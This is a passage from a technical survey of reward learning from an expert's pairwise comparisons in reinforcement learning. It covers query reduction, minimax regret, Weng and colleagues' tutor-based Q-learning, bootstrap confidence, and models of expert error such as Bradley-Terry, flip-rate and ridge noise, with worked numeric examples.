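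The agent ranks the remaining questions from all states by estimating how evenly each one would cut the set of possible rewards. The method that worked best draws 5,000 possible rewards at random and counts how many fall on each side of the cut. If a question splits them 2,500 to 2,500, either answer removes about half of the set, whereas a question that splits them 4,900 to 100 will probably remove very little. Gilbert and colleagues also tried counting how many other open questions each answer would settle, which was nearly as effective but requires the agent to solve many more linear programs.

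The third change lets the agent accept a comparison when the linear program's minimum is slightly below zero. The tolerance in round t is e⁻ᵗ, which is about 0.37 in the first round and less than 0.01 by the fifth. The agent may choose the wrong list in an early round, but it recalculates all the lists in later rounds and cannot stop until the tolerance is close to zero. These mistakes are temporary because they add no constraint on the rewards, whereas a wrong answer from the expert adds one that the agent never removes.

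On randomly generated tasks with 300 states, the three changes reduced the number of questions from about 120 to about 40. Adding ranks increased the number of questions much more than adding states did. In a preliminary test, Gilbert and colleagues delayed questions over three whole rounds and needed only about 25 for a task with 50 states and ten ranks. However, delaying questions can make the number of lists the agent has to keep grow very rapidly.

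*Solving MDPs with Unknown Rewards Using Nondominated Vector-Valued Functions* (Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy, 2016) describes an agent that delays its questions even further. The agent first computes an approximate collection of all the lists that could be best under some reward, then questions the expert using the same three tests. The collection does not depend on anyone's preferences, so the agent can reuse it for different people.

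Even when there are few questions, each one may be hard to answer. With a discount factor of 0.95, the counts in a list can add up to almost 20, and most of them are fractions. In a task with ten ranks, the expert may have to compare ten such numbers with ten others. Gilbert and colleagues argue that making these comparisons is much less demanding than specifying a reward, but their experiments were simulations and did not measure human effort.

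### Choosing the policy with the smallest possible regret

Regan and Boutilier also keep a set of possible rewards and cut it with each answer, but they do not require the agent to settle every comparison. Instead, the agent chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. The regret of a policy is how much less it earns than the best policy would, and the worst case covers every reward that is still possible:

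worst-case regret of π = max over possible r of (best value under r − value of π under r).

Suppose bad is worth 0, good is worth 1 and fair has an unknown value x between 0 and 1. The agent must choose between five fairs, worth 5x, and three goods plus two bads, worth 3. Choosing the fairs could lose up to 3 and choosing the mixture could lose up to 2, so the agent chooses the mixture. If it then learns that x is at least 0.5, choosing the fairs could lose at most 0.5, so it switches. It can stop there if a loss of 0.5 is acceptable. Interactive value iteration doesn't guarantee a limit on the loss if the agent stops early.

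Regan and Boutilier's agent asks the expert whether the reward for one action in one state is at least some number b. Gilbert and colleagues object that such questions can be hard to answer, but Regan and Boutilier had already noted that a gamble can replace the number. Asking whether "fair" is worth at least 0.5 is the same as asking whether the expert would prefer a fair outcome for certain or a coin toss between a good outcome and a bad one.

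To choose which reward to ask about, the agent scores the reward for each action in each state. It multiplies the reward's uncertainty, measured by the width of its interval, by how often the current policy, or the rival policy that would cause the most regret, takes that action in that state. It then asks whether the reward with the highest score is above or below the midpoint of its interval, so either answer halves the interval.

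This leaves most of the reward unknown. On 20 random tasks with 10 states and 5 actions, the agent reached zero worst-case regret after fewer than 100 questions on average, with 67.8% of the initial uncertainty about the rewards remaining. In a server-allocation task of the same size as the one Gilbert and colleagues used, regret fell to almost zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the 900 combinations of state and action. These counts are not directly comparable with the 66.3 questions in the later study, because the agent in that study knew the order of all the rewards from the start and asked more complicated questions.

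The main drawback is the amount of computation required. Finding the exact policy with the smallest worst-case regret is practical only for small tasks, and Regan and Boutilier used an approximation for the servers. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, they later sped up the calculation by keeping a limited collection of policies that could be best under some reward, and adding or removing policies as the answers came in. Their 2009 method also treats each answer as correct, and they left noisy answers to future work.

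### What one wrong answer does

Suppose again that bad is worth 0 and good is worth 1, and that fair is worth 0.7. The agent knows only that fair is worth between 0 and 1. It asks the expert three questions, and the expert gets the first one wrong.

| Question | True values | Expert's choice | Range left for fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One good + one bad, or two fairs? | 1 and 1.4 | One good + one bad (wrong) | 0 to 0.5 |
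| Three fairs, or one good + two bads? | 2.1 and 1 | Three fairs | 0.33 to 0.5 |
| Five fairs, or two goods + three bads? | 3.5 and 2 | Five fairs | 0.4 to 0.5 |

The agent now has to compare three goods plus two bads with five fairs. The mixture is worth 3. According to the agent's constraints, the fairs are worth between 2 and 2.5, so it picks the mixture without asking, even though the fairs are really worth 3.5.

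An ordinary lapse is enough to cause this. A noisy expert with a precision of 5 would get the first question wrong about 12% of the time, as in the highway example.

More questions will not reveal the mistake. The agent asks only when some possible rewards favour one list and others favour the other. Whichever list the expert picks, the rewards that favour it remain possible, so the set of possible rewards never becomes empty and her answers never appear to conflict. In the example, every remaining question depends on whether fair is above or below some value between 0.4 and 0.5. The expert will correctly say "above" each time. The lower limit rises towards 0.5, and the agent becomes increasingly certain of a value that is wrong by at least 0.2.

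Weng and colleagues warn that with an unreliable expert, the set of possible rewards "may easily collapse". If this means that no possible reward is left, it can happen when the answers come from a fixed dataset, or when the agent asks about something its constraints have already settled. It cannot happen while the agent chooses its questions by the rule above, but the set then shrinks around the wrong values, which is harder to notice because the set still shrinks normally.

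Adam and Destercke (2021), in *Possibilistic Preference Elicitation by Minimax Regret*, describe the same effect in one-off choices between options with several features. Their agent compares its current recommendation with the option that could cause the most regret, which also guarantees that the set never becomes empty. They simulated 200 people who answered correctly 70% of the time and at random otherwise. When the agent treated every answer as certain, the regret it calculated fell with each question, but the real regret could rise. On a scale from 0 to 1, its final recommendations were on average 0.105 worse than the best option, compared with 0.043 when it gave each answer only partial confidence. Such error-tolerant questioning methods are discussed later.

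An agent that minimises regret can rely on its worst-case guarantee only if the expert's answers are correct. In the example with five fairs, the first answer would already mislead it. With fair capped at 0.5, the agent calculates that choosing the mixture has a worst-case regret of zero, when it actually loses 0.5.

Some wrong answers are harmless. In Weng's two-state task, the agent should take the risk whenever the middle reward is below 0.8. If the true value is 0.7 and a wrong answer caps it at 0.5, the agent still chooses the right policy. The same cap leads to a wrong choice only when the threshold is between 0.5 and 0.7, as in the choice between five fairs and three goods plus two bads, where the threshold is 0.6.

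Asking fewer questions also gives the expert fewer chances to make a mistake. If she errs independently on 1% of questions, the chance of at least one wrong answer is about 85% over 189 questions and 48% over 66. But the questions that save the most effort cut the set of possible rewards in half, so a wrong answer to one of them discards half of the set, including the true reward.

The agent could discover the mistake only by asking a question it thinks it can already answer. If it asked the expert to choose between five fairs and a mix of three goods and two bads, she would correctly pick the fairs. Fair would then have to be worth at least 0.6, which contradicts the cap of 0.5. The agent would know that at least one answer was wrong, but not which one. Weng and colleagues replace the hard constraints with probabilities, so the agent doesn't have to discard answers.

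## Learning rewards from a tutor who makes mistakes

Weng and colleagues keep the lists of counts and the comparison questions from interactive value iteration. But each answer from the expert, whom they call a tutor, makes some reward values more plausible and others less so, without ruling any out. The agent also starts without a model of the task, so it has to learn by trying actions.

### From constraints to likelihoods

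The expert follows the Bradley-Terry formula from the first section, applied to lists of counts. If rᵢ is the unknown reward for rank i, the chance that she picks list v over list v′ is

P(v over v′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c Σ (vᵢ − v′ᵢ) rᵢ)).

The hard constraints forced this sum to be zero or more. Here, picking v only makes a positive sum more likely, by an amount that depends on the precision c.

The agent then looks for the rewards that make the answers it received most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. It multiplies the probabilities of all the answers or, equivalently, adds up their logarithms:

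L(r) = Σ log P(list she picked over list she rejected), summed over all answers.

In the earlier example, with fair really worth 0.7 and a precision of 5, the expert wrongly picked one good plus one bad over two fairs, then correctly picked three fairs over one good plus two bads and five fairs over two goods plus three bads.

The agent can use probabilities to check how well any value of fair explains these answers. If fair is worth 0.48, two fairs are worth 0.96 and the mixture is worth 1. The difference is 0.04, so the chance of the first answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2)), or 0.55. The table shows the same calculation for other values and adds a fourth answer, in which the expert correctly picks five fairs over three goods plus two bads.

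| Value of fair | Answer 1 (wrong) | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | First three together | Answer 4 | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.267 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.436 | 0.05 | 0.021 |
| 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.211 | 0.68 | 0.143 |
| 0.70 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.119 | 0.92 | 0.110 |
| 0.80 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.047 | 0.99 | 0.047 |

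After three answers, the likelihood peaks at about 0.48. The answers are 3.7 times as likely under that value as under the true value of 0.7, a ratio far too small to rule out 0.7. If the agent had to choose now between five fairs and a mixture of three goods and two bads, it would still wrongly choose the mixture, because it would value the fairs at 2.4 and the mixture at 3.

The fourth answer moves the peak to about 0.63. Five fairs are now worth about 3.2, so the agent switches to the right choice. An expert with this precision gives the correct fourth answer 92% of the time. If she gives the wrong one, the estimate only falls to 0.47, because the agent already expected that answer.

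### When the agent asks

The agent also needs a measure of how reliable its estimate is. Weng and colleagues use the bootstrap, which measures how much an estimate depends on the particular data behind it. From its n stored answers, the agent draws n at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some answers can appear more than once and others not at all. It fits the rewards to this sample and repeats the process many times. The middle 90% of the fitted values for each reward, for example, give an interval for that reward.

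Three answers produce only 27 equally likely samples, few enough to work out all of them. In the eight samples that leave out the wrong answer, every answer favours the fairs, so the fitted value of fair rises to its limit of 1. One sample contains the wrong answer three times and gives fair a value of 0. The other 18 give values between 0.38 and 0.49. The middle 90% of the values therefore runs from 0.38 to 1, which includes the true value.

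The agent uses these intervals to compute a range for the chance that the expert prefers v to v′. To find the highest chance, it takes the upper end of the interval for every rank that v has more of, and the lower end for every rank that v′ has more of. Swapping the ends gives the lowest chance. The agent picks v if the whole range is above one half, picks v′ if the whole range is below, and asks the expert if the range includes one half.

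The predicted chance that the expert prefers five fairs to three goods plus two bads ranges from under 1% to over 99%. The agent therefore asks the expert to compare the two, and the answer corrects its mistake. With hard constraints, the agent would never have asked this question.

Using a separate interval for each reward can also lead to needless questions. Suppose there is a fourth rank, excellent, worth 1. Fair could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6 and good from 0.6 to 0.9, but in every sample the two add up to 1.2, so one fair plus one good beats one bad plus one excellent. But the separate intervals allow totals from 0.9 to 1.5, so the agent asks anyway.

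### Learning by trying actions

Q-learning is a standard way to learn a policy without a model of the task. The agent keeps an estimate of Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s, and corrects it after every step. In the method of Weng and colleagues, each Q(s, a) is a list of counts. The agent also records B(s), the action it currently considers best in state s, and usually takes that action, with an occasional random one so that it keeps exploring. After moving from state s to state s′, it updates

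Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [e + γ Q(s′, B(s′)) − Q(s, a)],

where e marks the rank it has just received, as before, and α sets the size of the correction.

Suppose the current list is 2 bads, 3 fairs and 1 good. The agent receives a fair, and the best action in the next state has a list of 0 bads, 2 fairs and 4 goods. With γ = 0.95, the new estimate is 0 bads, 2.9 fairs and 3.8 goods. With α = 0.1, the agent moves the current list a tenth of the way toward that estimate, to 1.8 bads, 2.99 fairs and 1.28 goods.

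The update may have changed which action is best. If the agent took an action other than B(s), it compares that action's new list with the list for B(s). If it took B(s), it compares B(s) with every alternative, since any of them might now be better.

A routine called getBest makes each comparison:

1. If there are no stored answers, ask the expert.
2. Otherwise, predict her preference and the range around it. If the range excludes one half, adopt the prediction.
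3. If the range includes one half, ask her, store the answer and fit the rewards again.
4. Return the action she picked.

In the last step, the agent follows the expert's answer even if it conflicts with the newly fitted rewards. A wrong answer therefore determines the current choice, and the agent can reverse that choice only when it next compares actions in that state. Her answer remains useful for learning the rewards even as the agent's lists change, because she compared two particular lists, whether or not they were good estimates.

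When the agent learns by trial, unlike in value iteration, two lists can have different totals, because all lists start empty and fill up as the agent tries actions. Setting the lowest reward to 0 is then no longer harmless. If bad is worth 0, an untried action looks exactly as good as one that has brought only bads. The expert may also have to compare lists of different lengths, which reflect what the agent has tried as much as what the actions lead to.

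### What the experiments measured

Weng and colleagues tested the method on randomly generated tasks with 5 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. The true rewards were whole numbers between 0 and 99. Each run lasted 100,000 steps, and the results are averages over 20 runs.

| What varied | What stayed fixed | Share of comparisons sent to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 25 ranks | 100 states | Between 8% and 20%, rising with the number of ranks |
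| 100 to 500 states | 20 ranks | Between 10% and 16%, rising with the number of states |

The fitted model therefore handled at least four comparisons in five. To check whether this made the policy worse, Weng and colleagues compared the agent with one that asks the expert every time. The average loss was below 1% for every number of states they tried.

These shares may still amount to many questions. The paper does not report how many the agent asked, but the published algorithm makes at least one comparison per step, or 100,000 per run, and 8% of that is 8,000 questions. The number could be much lower if the agent first set aside comparisons that the order of the ranks already settles, as the paper suggests elsewhere. Interactive value iteration needed fewer than 200 questions in the server and care tasks, but it had a model of each task.

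The loss is a percentage of the highest reward for a single step. The value of a state can be up to 20 times that reward, so a loss of under 1% is very small. But the calculation credits the agent with the best action in each state under the true rewards, even if the agent would have picked another, so a wrong choice counts only through its effect on the estimates for earlier states.

The experiments do not show how much expert error the method can tolerate. The paper neither states nor varies the simulated expert's error rate. It also omits the precision, the number of bootstrap samples and the confidence level. Weng and colleagues describe the agent that always asks as equivalent to ordinary Q-learning with the true reward, which holds only if the expert never makes mistakes. A test of error tolerance would use the same unreliable expert for this method and one with hard constraints, then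 increase the expert's error rate.

Weng and colleagues presented the method at a workshop in Prague in September 2013. They called the results preliminary and planned to test the method on more realistic tasks. Later evidence suggests that tolerance to errors needs testing. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark that simulates several kinds of imperfect expert, found that the leading preference-learning methods of the time often did poorly when some answers were wrong.

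### The precision is fixed, but the scale is not

The running example fixes the precision and the two end rewards, which together are a real assumption about the expert. With the same four answers, a precision of 1 would put fair at 0.95 and a precision of 20 would put it at 0.60. With either precision, as with the example's own, the agent chooses correctly between five fairs and three goods plus two bads. But with fair at 0.95, it would wrongly prefer four fairs, worth 2.8, to three goods plus one bad, worth 3.

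Weng and colleagues instead hold the precision c constant, let the top reward vary while fitting, and rescale it to 1 afterwards. The answers depend only on precision multiplied by reward, so the value of c only sets the units. If the answers look consistent, the fitted top reward grows, which has the same effect as a higher precision.

This removes the need to guess how reliable the expert is, but it can mislead the agent when there are few answers. In the example, the first three answers are consistent with each other if fair is worth between 0.4 and 0.5. With a free scale, the agent can make them as probable as it likes by increasing the top reward, so the best fit is an expert who never errs. The fourth answer is inconsistent with the first three, and adding it changes the fitted precision to about 1.3 and puts fair at 0.84. That is further from the truth than the 0.63 the agent would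 get if it knew the precision. The next section discusses better ways to estimate reliability.

### Too confident after too few answers

The bootstrap understates uncertainty when the agent has few stored answers. With only one, every sample is a copy of it, every fit is the same, and the interval has no width, so the agent appears completely certain. In the example, the first wrong answer alone would put fair at 0, and the agent would have no reason to ask a second question.

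Correct answers can cause the same problem. If the expert had answered all three questions correctly, each answer would have favoured the fairs. The best fit would be fair = 1 in every sample, so the interval would again have no width, and the agent would treat a fair as equal to a good with no uncertainty. To correct this, it needs an answer to a comparison that the fairs lose, such as four fairs against three goods plus one bad, but it has no reason to ask.

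With a free scale, the likelihood has no maximum in these cases, and the fitted values depend on where the search stops. The agents in the experiments kept asking questions, so the program must have handled the first few answers in a way the paper does not describe. A prior over the rewards, like the one Lopes and colleagues use for demonstrations, would be a natural remedy because it would keep the values from going to their limits and leave some uncertainty after the first answer.

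A few more answers do not fully solve the problem. *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014) warns that percentile intervals, which Weng and colleagues use, are too narrow for small samples. An interval that is too narrow makes the agent stop asking too soon. The bootstrap also treats the answers as a random sample, but this agent chooses each question based on the earlier answers.

### Mistakes the agent stops checking

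The agent stops asking about a comparison once it is confident of the result, so if it is wrong, it gets no more direct evidence to correct the mistake. Mistakes are still easier to correct than with hard constraints, because the agent refits all the rewards after every answer, and an answer about one pair of lists can change its estimate for another. But once every interval is narrow enough, the agent stops asking questions altogether, and any remaining mistake is as permanent as a wrong constraint.

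The paper offers no guarantee that this is rare, but a later method does for a related problem. In *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023) study an agent that faces a new situation in each round, chooses among several actions and can ask a noisy expert to compare two of them. The agent keeps a set of possible preference functions, each of which predicts how strongly the expert prefers one action to another in any situation. It drops a function only when the function's predictions differ too much, in total, from the agent's own past predictions on the questions it asked. If all the remaining functions agree on the best action, the agent takes it without asking. Otherwise, it asks the expert to compare two actions that could still be best.

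Sekhari and colleagues set the tolerance so that, with a chosen high probability, the true function stays in the set for the whole run. While it does, the agent never skips a question about an action that it has wrongly dismissed. They also prove limits on the total loss and the number of questions. Leaving out smaller factors, these grow as

loss: min(√T, d/Δ), questions: min(T, d²/Δ²).

Here T is the number of rounds, d measures how complicated the possible preference functions are, and Δ is the smallest margin by which the best action beats any other. Halving the margin can quadruple the limit on questions. This is partly unavoidable. They prove that any method with the best possible worst-case loss must, on some problems, ask a number of questions proportional to T.

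An extension of the method handles tasks with many steps by running a separate copy of it for each step. The expert then judges two actions by how well things would go if she took over afterwards. Choosing the better action at each step can produce a policy that outperforms her own.

The guarantee holds only if the true preference function is among those the agent considers and the agent knows how preferences turn into answer probabilities, which in the Bradley-Terry case includes knowing the precision. The work is also purely theoretical, with practical versions left to future research. Still, it provides a known limit on how often the agent will be confidently wrong, which the bootstrap intervals lack.

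### Not all errors are close calls

Multiplying the probabilities of the answers assumes that errors are independent, which is not true of a systematically mistaken expert. The Bradley-Terry formula also assumes errors are rare on easy questions, but people press the wrong key on those too.

Suppose the agent had also asked the expert, at the start, to compare five fairs with one good plus four bads. The true values are 3.5 and 1, so at a precision of 5 she should get this wrong about four times in a million. A wrong answer is so unlikely if fair is near 0.7 that the model lowers its estimate of fair. Adding this wrong answer to the four answers in the table moves the estimate from 0.63 back to 0.47, and the agent again chooses wrongly between five fairs and three goods plus two bads.

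*Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) describes a similar problem in practice. It first used a Bradley-Terry fit to rank an agent's trajectories, but a single wrong answer often reordered the ranking dramatically. A least-squares fit based on a related model was more robust. Weng and colleagues' method is probably less vulnerable to this problem, because it estimates one number per rank and every answer can affect all of those numbers, whereas a separate score for each trajectory may depend on only a few comparisons.

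The type of error can matter more than the error rate. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, trained agents to land a simulated spacecraft using only comparisons of what happened from a given moment on. The average score was 262 without errors. With about 25% of the answers wrong, it was 258 when the errors were concentrated near ties, but 70 when they occurred at random, regardless of how clear the question was.

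Random errors do more harm than errors near ties because they weaken the clear comparisons too. At a 25% error rate, random errors halve the average signal from each comparison, whereas errors near ties leave the clear comparisons almost intact. Adding a critic, a learned estimate of how promising each state is, can also help. Yu subtracted the critic's prediction for each comparison, and that version still scored 259 with random errors.

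These agents do not fit rewards to ranks, so their scores do not carry over to the method of Weng and colleagues. But the scores show that Bradley-Terry errors alone would make an easy test. An expert who answers randomly when tired could do much more damage at the same overall error rate.

### What became of ranks and tutors

Later researchers mostly studied either ranks or unreliable experts, not both. Gilbert, Weng and others kept the ranks in *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration*, but again assumed an expert who never errs.

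Another approach is to do without the tutor. In *Quantile Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert and Weng (2016) judge a policy by a quantile of its outcomes, such as the median. Finding a median requires only the order of the outcomes, so the agent needs no numerical rewards and nobody has to answer questions. The agent in *Deep Ordinal Reinforcement Learning* (Zap, Joppen and Fürnkranz, 2019) also learns without a tutor. It records how often each action leads to each rank, and scores an action by its chance of getting a better rank than the alternatives, counting ties as half. On several standard test problems, it performed about as well as agents trained on the numerical rewards.

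An agent that learns without an expert avoids wrong answers, but it never learns how far apart the ranks are. Suppose one action leads to a good outcome 60% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time, while another always leads to a fair outcome. If an expert values bad at 0, fair at 0.7 and good at 1, they prefer the second action, since the first is worth only 0.6 on average. The first action ranks higher by both the median and the score of Zap and colleagues, because good beats fair 60% of the time, and it would still rank higher if the bad outcome were a disaster.

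The model of the unreliable expert later became more widely used, though not because of this paper. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which Weng and Hüllermeier co-wrote, describes the Bradley-Terry model as the prevalent way to learn a reward from comparisons, and as a way to allow for a noisy expert. In the usual version, a neural network calculates the reward directly from states and actions, so the environment does not have to supply ranks. The formula also has no separate precision parameter, because the scale of the rewards is not fixed in advance, as in the fit that Weng and colleagues use.

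Later work uses ranks again, this time in the expert's answers. The expert picks the better option and also says how much better it is, for example "slightly" or "much". *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) compared binary answers with 3-level and 5-level scales when training reward models for language models, and found that finer scales gave more accurate models. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) learns from the data how large a difference in reward each level represents, and includes a middle level for options that are about equally good.

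More detailed answers help only if people can give them consistently. Wirth and colleagues had already noted in 2017 that a ranking contains more information than a simple preference, but that it is unclear whether experts can convey that information reliably.

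## Modelling the expert's errors and estimating reliability

An agent that allows for mistakes needs an error model, which gives the chance of a wrong answer to each question. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a wrong answer to an easy question is almost impossible. In the running example, one such mistake lowered the estimated value of "fair" from 0.63 to 0.47, further from its true value of 0.7. The same mistake has quite a different effect under other error models.

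### Three ways to be wrong

The Bradley-Terry model uses a logistic formula, so most errors occur when the two options differ little in reward. With a constant flip rate, every question has the same chance of a wrong answer, as if the expert always knew which option was better but sometimes pressed the wrong key.

Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, use a "ridge" model, in which the expert makes mistakes only when the difference is smaller than a margin δ. If option A is worth z more than option B (so z is negative when B is better), she picks A with probability

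P(A over B) = (δ + z) / 2δ, for z between −δ and δ.

The expert's chance of error is 50% at a tie, falls linearly to zero at the margin, and stays at zero beyond it.

With the settings in this table, all three models give the same result for the highway question, where the difference is 0.4 and an expert with precision 5 errs 12% of the time.

| Error model | Difference of 0.1 | Difference of 0.4 | Difference of 1 |
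|---|---|---|---|
| Constant flip rate of 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Logistic, precision 5 | 38% | 12% | 0.7% |
| Ridge, margin 0.525 | 40% | 12% | 0% |

The choice of model affects what the agent can learn from the expert's mistakes. Skalse and colleagues point out that an agent can infer how far apart two options are from logistic errors, but only their order from error-free answers. For example, if the expert picks A in 62% of repeats and the agent knows her precision is 5, it can work out that A is better by 0.1. With a constant flip rate, she errs equally often however far apart the options are, so the agent cannot infer the difference from her error frequency. If the flip rate were 12%, an agent that wrongly assumed logistic errors with precision 5 would conclude that every difference was 0.4.

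The models also give different results for the slip in the running example, where the expert picked one good plus four bads over five fairs and was wrong by 2.5. Under the ridge model, this answer is impossible if fair is worth 0.7, and no other value of fair fits all five answers, so the agent has no possible value left. A model with a constant flip rate only counts how many answers each value contradicts. Values between 0.4 and 0.5 contradict two of the five answers, and so do values above 0.6, so the agent cannot choose between these two ranges.

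A mixture works better here. It assumes that the expert answers by the Bradley-Terry model with precision 5, and that 5% of her answers then flip. Under this model, the best estimate of fair is 0.64 with or without the slip, because the flip rate accounts for the slip and the logistic part still uses the close comparisons.

Akrour and colleagues were aware that one unusually large mistake could stop the agent from finding a reward that fits everything else. Their agent lets the margin vary from answer to answer, with every value between 0 and a limit M equally likely. Averaging the ridge formula over those values gives

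P(A over B) = 1/2 + (z / 2M) · (1 + log(M / |z|)), for z between −M and M.

With M = 1, the chance of error is 33% at a difference of 0.1, 12% at 0.4 and zero from 1 upwards. The slip of 2.5 would still be impossible, so M has to be larger than any difference the expert might get wrong. M is in the same units as the reward, so a designer can set it by asking how big a difference the expert could overlook, which is easier to think about than a precision.

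### Errors that depend on what the expert sees

All three models ignore what the two options look like. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, define feature-dependent noise as error whose probability depends on observable features of the options. They write N(A, B) for the chance that the expert's answer to this particular pair flips. If P₀ is the chance of each choice without flips, then

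P(A over B) = (1 − N) · P₀(A over B) + N · P₀(B over A).

A constant N reduces to the ordinary flip rate. The expert from the first section who cannot see light contact between bumpers has an N close to 1 for clips that contain it and close to 0 for all others. Li and colleagues give a similar example, in which two clips of a robot differ mainly in a barely visible football.

They simulate several ways the expert's errors could depend on the clips. In one, she makes more mistakes when two clips look alike. For instance, her answer is flipped with probability N = min(1, 1/D²), where D is the distance between the recordings. Her answer is then flipped 25% of the time for clips 2 units apart, and always for clips less than 1 unit apart. This is harsher than real confusion, since an expert who sees no difference would still guess right half the time. In another version, she makes more mistakes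 when there are large differences in the forces at a robot's joints, which make its movement look unstable.

A third kind places errors where the agent's learned reward predicts a near tie. Yu found that errors on truly close comparisons do little harm, but a pair that looks close to the agent may be an easy one it has not yet learned to judge, and a wrong answer then deprives it of information it needed. On a simulated running task with 40% of answers wrong, agents scored 309 when the errors fell at random and 2 when they fell on the agent's near ties. On a walking task with 30% wrong, the order reversed, with scores of 363 for random errors and 498 for errors on near ties. These are averages of five runs with a large spread, and the agents used a filter designed to catch random errors, so the size of the effect depends on the task and the algorithm.

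Li and colleagues also used vision-language models as the expert. When a small model judged images of a cart balancing a pole, 46% of its answers were wrong, barely better than guessing. The agent trained on these answers scored −201, compared with −2,237 when errors were random at the same rate (higher is better). Most of the model's mistakes were on pairs of similar images, so the agent could still learn from the clear comparisons. With a larger model that was wrong 7% of the time, the agent scored −158, worse than the −22 it scored with random errors at the same rate, but this comparison comes from a single run.

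An expert's overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to how much they can teach. Liu and colleagues similarly criticise giving each person a single precision, because it stays fixed across all contexts. One response is to let precision vary between questions. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) does this by giving less weight to comparisons where the answer is expected to be less reliable.

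### When the agent underrates the expert

The agent's estimate of the expert's reliability can also affect how many mistakes she makes. In *Programming by Feedback*, the agent shows one new behaviour at a time, and the expert says whether it is better than the best one so far. The agent updates its beliefs about her reward, then looks for a new behaviour that maximises the expected reward of the better of the two, new or old.

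Akrour and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 squares, where half of all moves fail. The simulated experts made mistakes according to the ridge model, with a limit M of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. A larger limit means a less competent expert. The agent assumed either the true limit or a larger one, so it either judged the expert's competence correctly or underestimated it. The results are averages over 21 runs.

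The agent's performance depended mainly on the expert's true competence, and less on the competence the agent assumed. But the expert made more mistakes when the agent underrated her, whatever her true competence. An agent that expects many errors learns less from each answer, so it improves slowly and keeps showing her poor behaviours. These are all about equally bad, so she makes more mistakes when comparing them. An agent that trusts a competent expert soon shows her better behaviours, which are easier to tell apart from the old ones.

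The experiment shows that trusting the expert too little hinders learning, but not that more trust is always better, because the agent was never allowed to overrate the expert. The simulated experts also followed the agent's own error model, which real people may not. The effect of too little trust may depend on the task, because on a pole-balancing problem the agent needed only two comparisons on average at every noise setting.

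### Why comparisons cannot separate precision from reward

In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of each answer depends only on the expert's precision multiplied by the difference in reward. We therefore can't tell from the answers alone whether an expert has a strong preference but answers carelessly, or has a weak preference and answers carefully. For example, an expert who errs on 12% of highway questions could have a precision of 5 and a reward difference of 0.4, or a precision of 1 and a reward difference of 2.

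If the agent only needs a good policy, this may not matter, since doubling all rewards does not change which policy is best. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a version of this for demonstrations. If the expert chooses actions by the noisy rule that Lopes and colleagues use, an agent that assumes the wrong precision still ranks all policies correctly. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) likewise notes that this rule tolerates any error in the precision. Both results assume the agent knows the expert's policy exactly and can rescale the reward freely, so they do not cover an agent that has only a handful of answers or a prior that limits the size of the reward. The reward's scale also matters when the agent has to weigh the learned reward against a known cost, such as fuel.

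The simplest solution is to fix the scale. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) studies rewards that are weighted sums of features, and requires the weights to add up to 1. Suppose the fitted product of precision and weight is 3 for safety and 2 for speed. Because the weights add up to 1, the precision is the sum of these products, 5, and the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. This works only if the questions vary enough. If every question offers one unit more safety for one unit less speed, the answers depend only on the difference between the two products, so 3 and 2 fit as well as 11 and 10.

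Fixing the scale is a convention, so it cannot be used to tell whether one expert cares more than another. It also assumes that precision is the same for every question. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives a small example in which this assumption fails. Suppose an expert looks carefully at one pair of options and only glances at the other two pairs. Over many repeats she picks A over B 55% of the time, A over C 55% and B over C 73%. The options she picks most often in each pair imply the ranking A, B, C. But the best Bradley-Terry fit with a single precision puts B above A, with rewards of 0.52 for A, 0.63 for B and 0 for C.

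Letting each pair have its own precision makes the model too flexible. The same paper proves that any reward that ranks each pair as the expert usually does can then fit the choice frequencies perfectly. For example, rewards of 100, 1 and 0 fit as well as rewards of 2, 1 and 0. An agent that varies precision between questions therefore needs information about reliability from a source other than the answers.

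### Questions with known answers

A test can provide such information. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) gave the expert a reward to pursue, asked her questions about it, and chose the precision that made her answers most probable. Since the agent knew the reward, precision was the only unknown. Their simulations used four such rewards with five answers each.

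Twenty answers give only a rough estimate of an expert's precision. If each test question has a difference of 0.4, an expert with precision 5 will get 17 or 18 right on average. With 16 right the estimate is 3.5, and with 19 right it is 7.4. About 8% of the time she will get all twenty right, and the best estimate is then infinite unless we put a prior on the precision.

The test must also resemble the real questions. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to get someone to answer as if a given reward were their own. A person may apply a stated rule very well but be much less consistent about what they themselves want.

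They used their estimates to measure how much a wrong precision harms the agent's policy. In simulated grid worlds, the agent received five pieces of feedback and chose among 1,000 candidate rewards. With noisy experts, a fitted precision led to much better policies than a default of 1, and to about the same results as the true value. Overestimating the precision did more harm than underestimating it.

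A high precision makes the agent treat every answer as strong evidence, including the wrong ones. Under the expert's true reward, a wrong answer to the highway question has a probability of 40% at a precision of 1, 12% at 5 and 0.03% at 20. An agent that assumes a precision of 20 will reject the true reward after one mistake unless other answers strongly support it.

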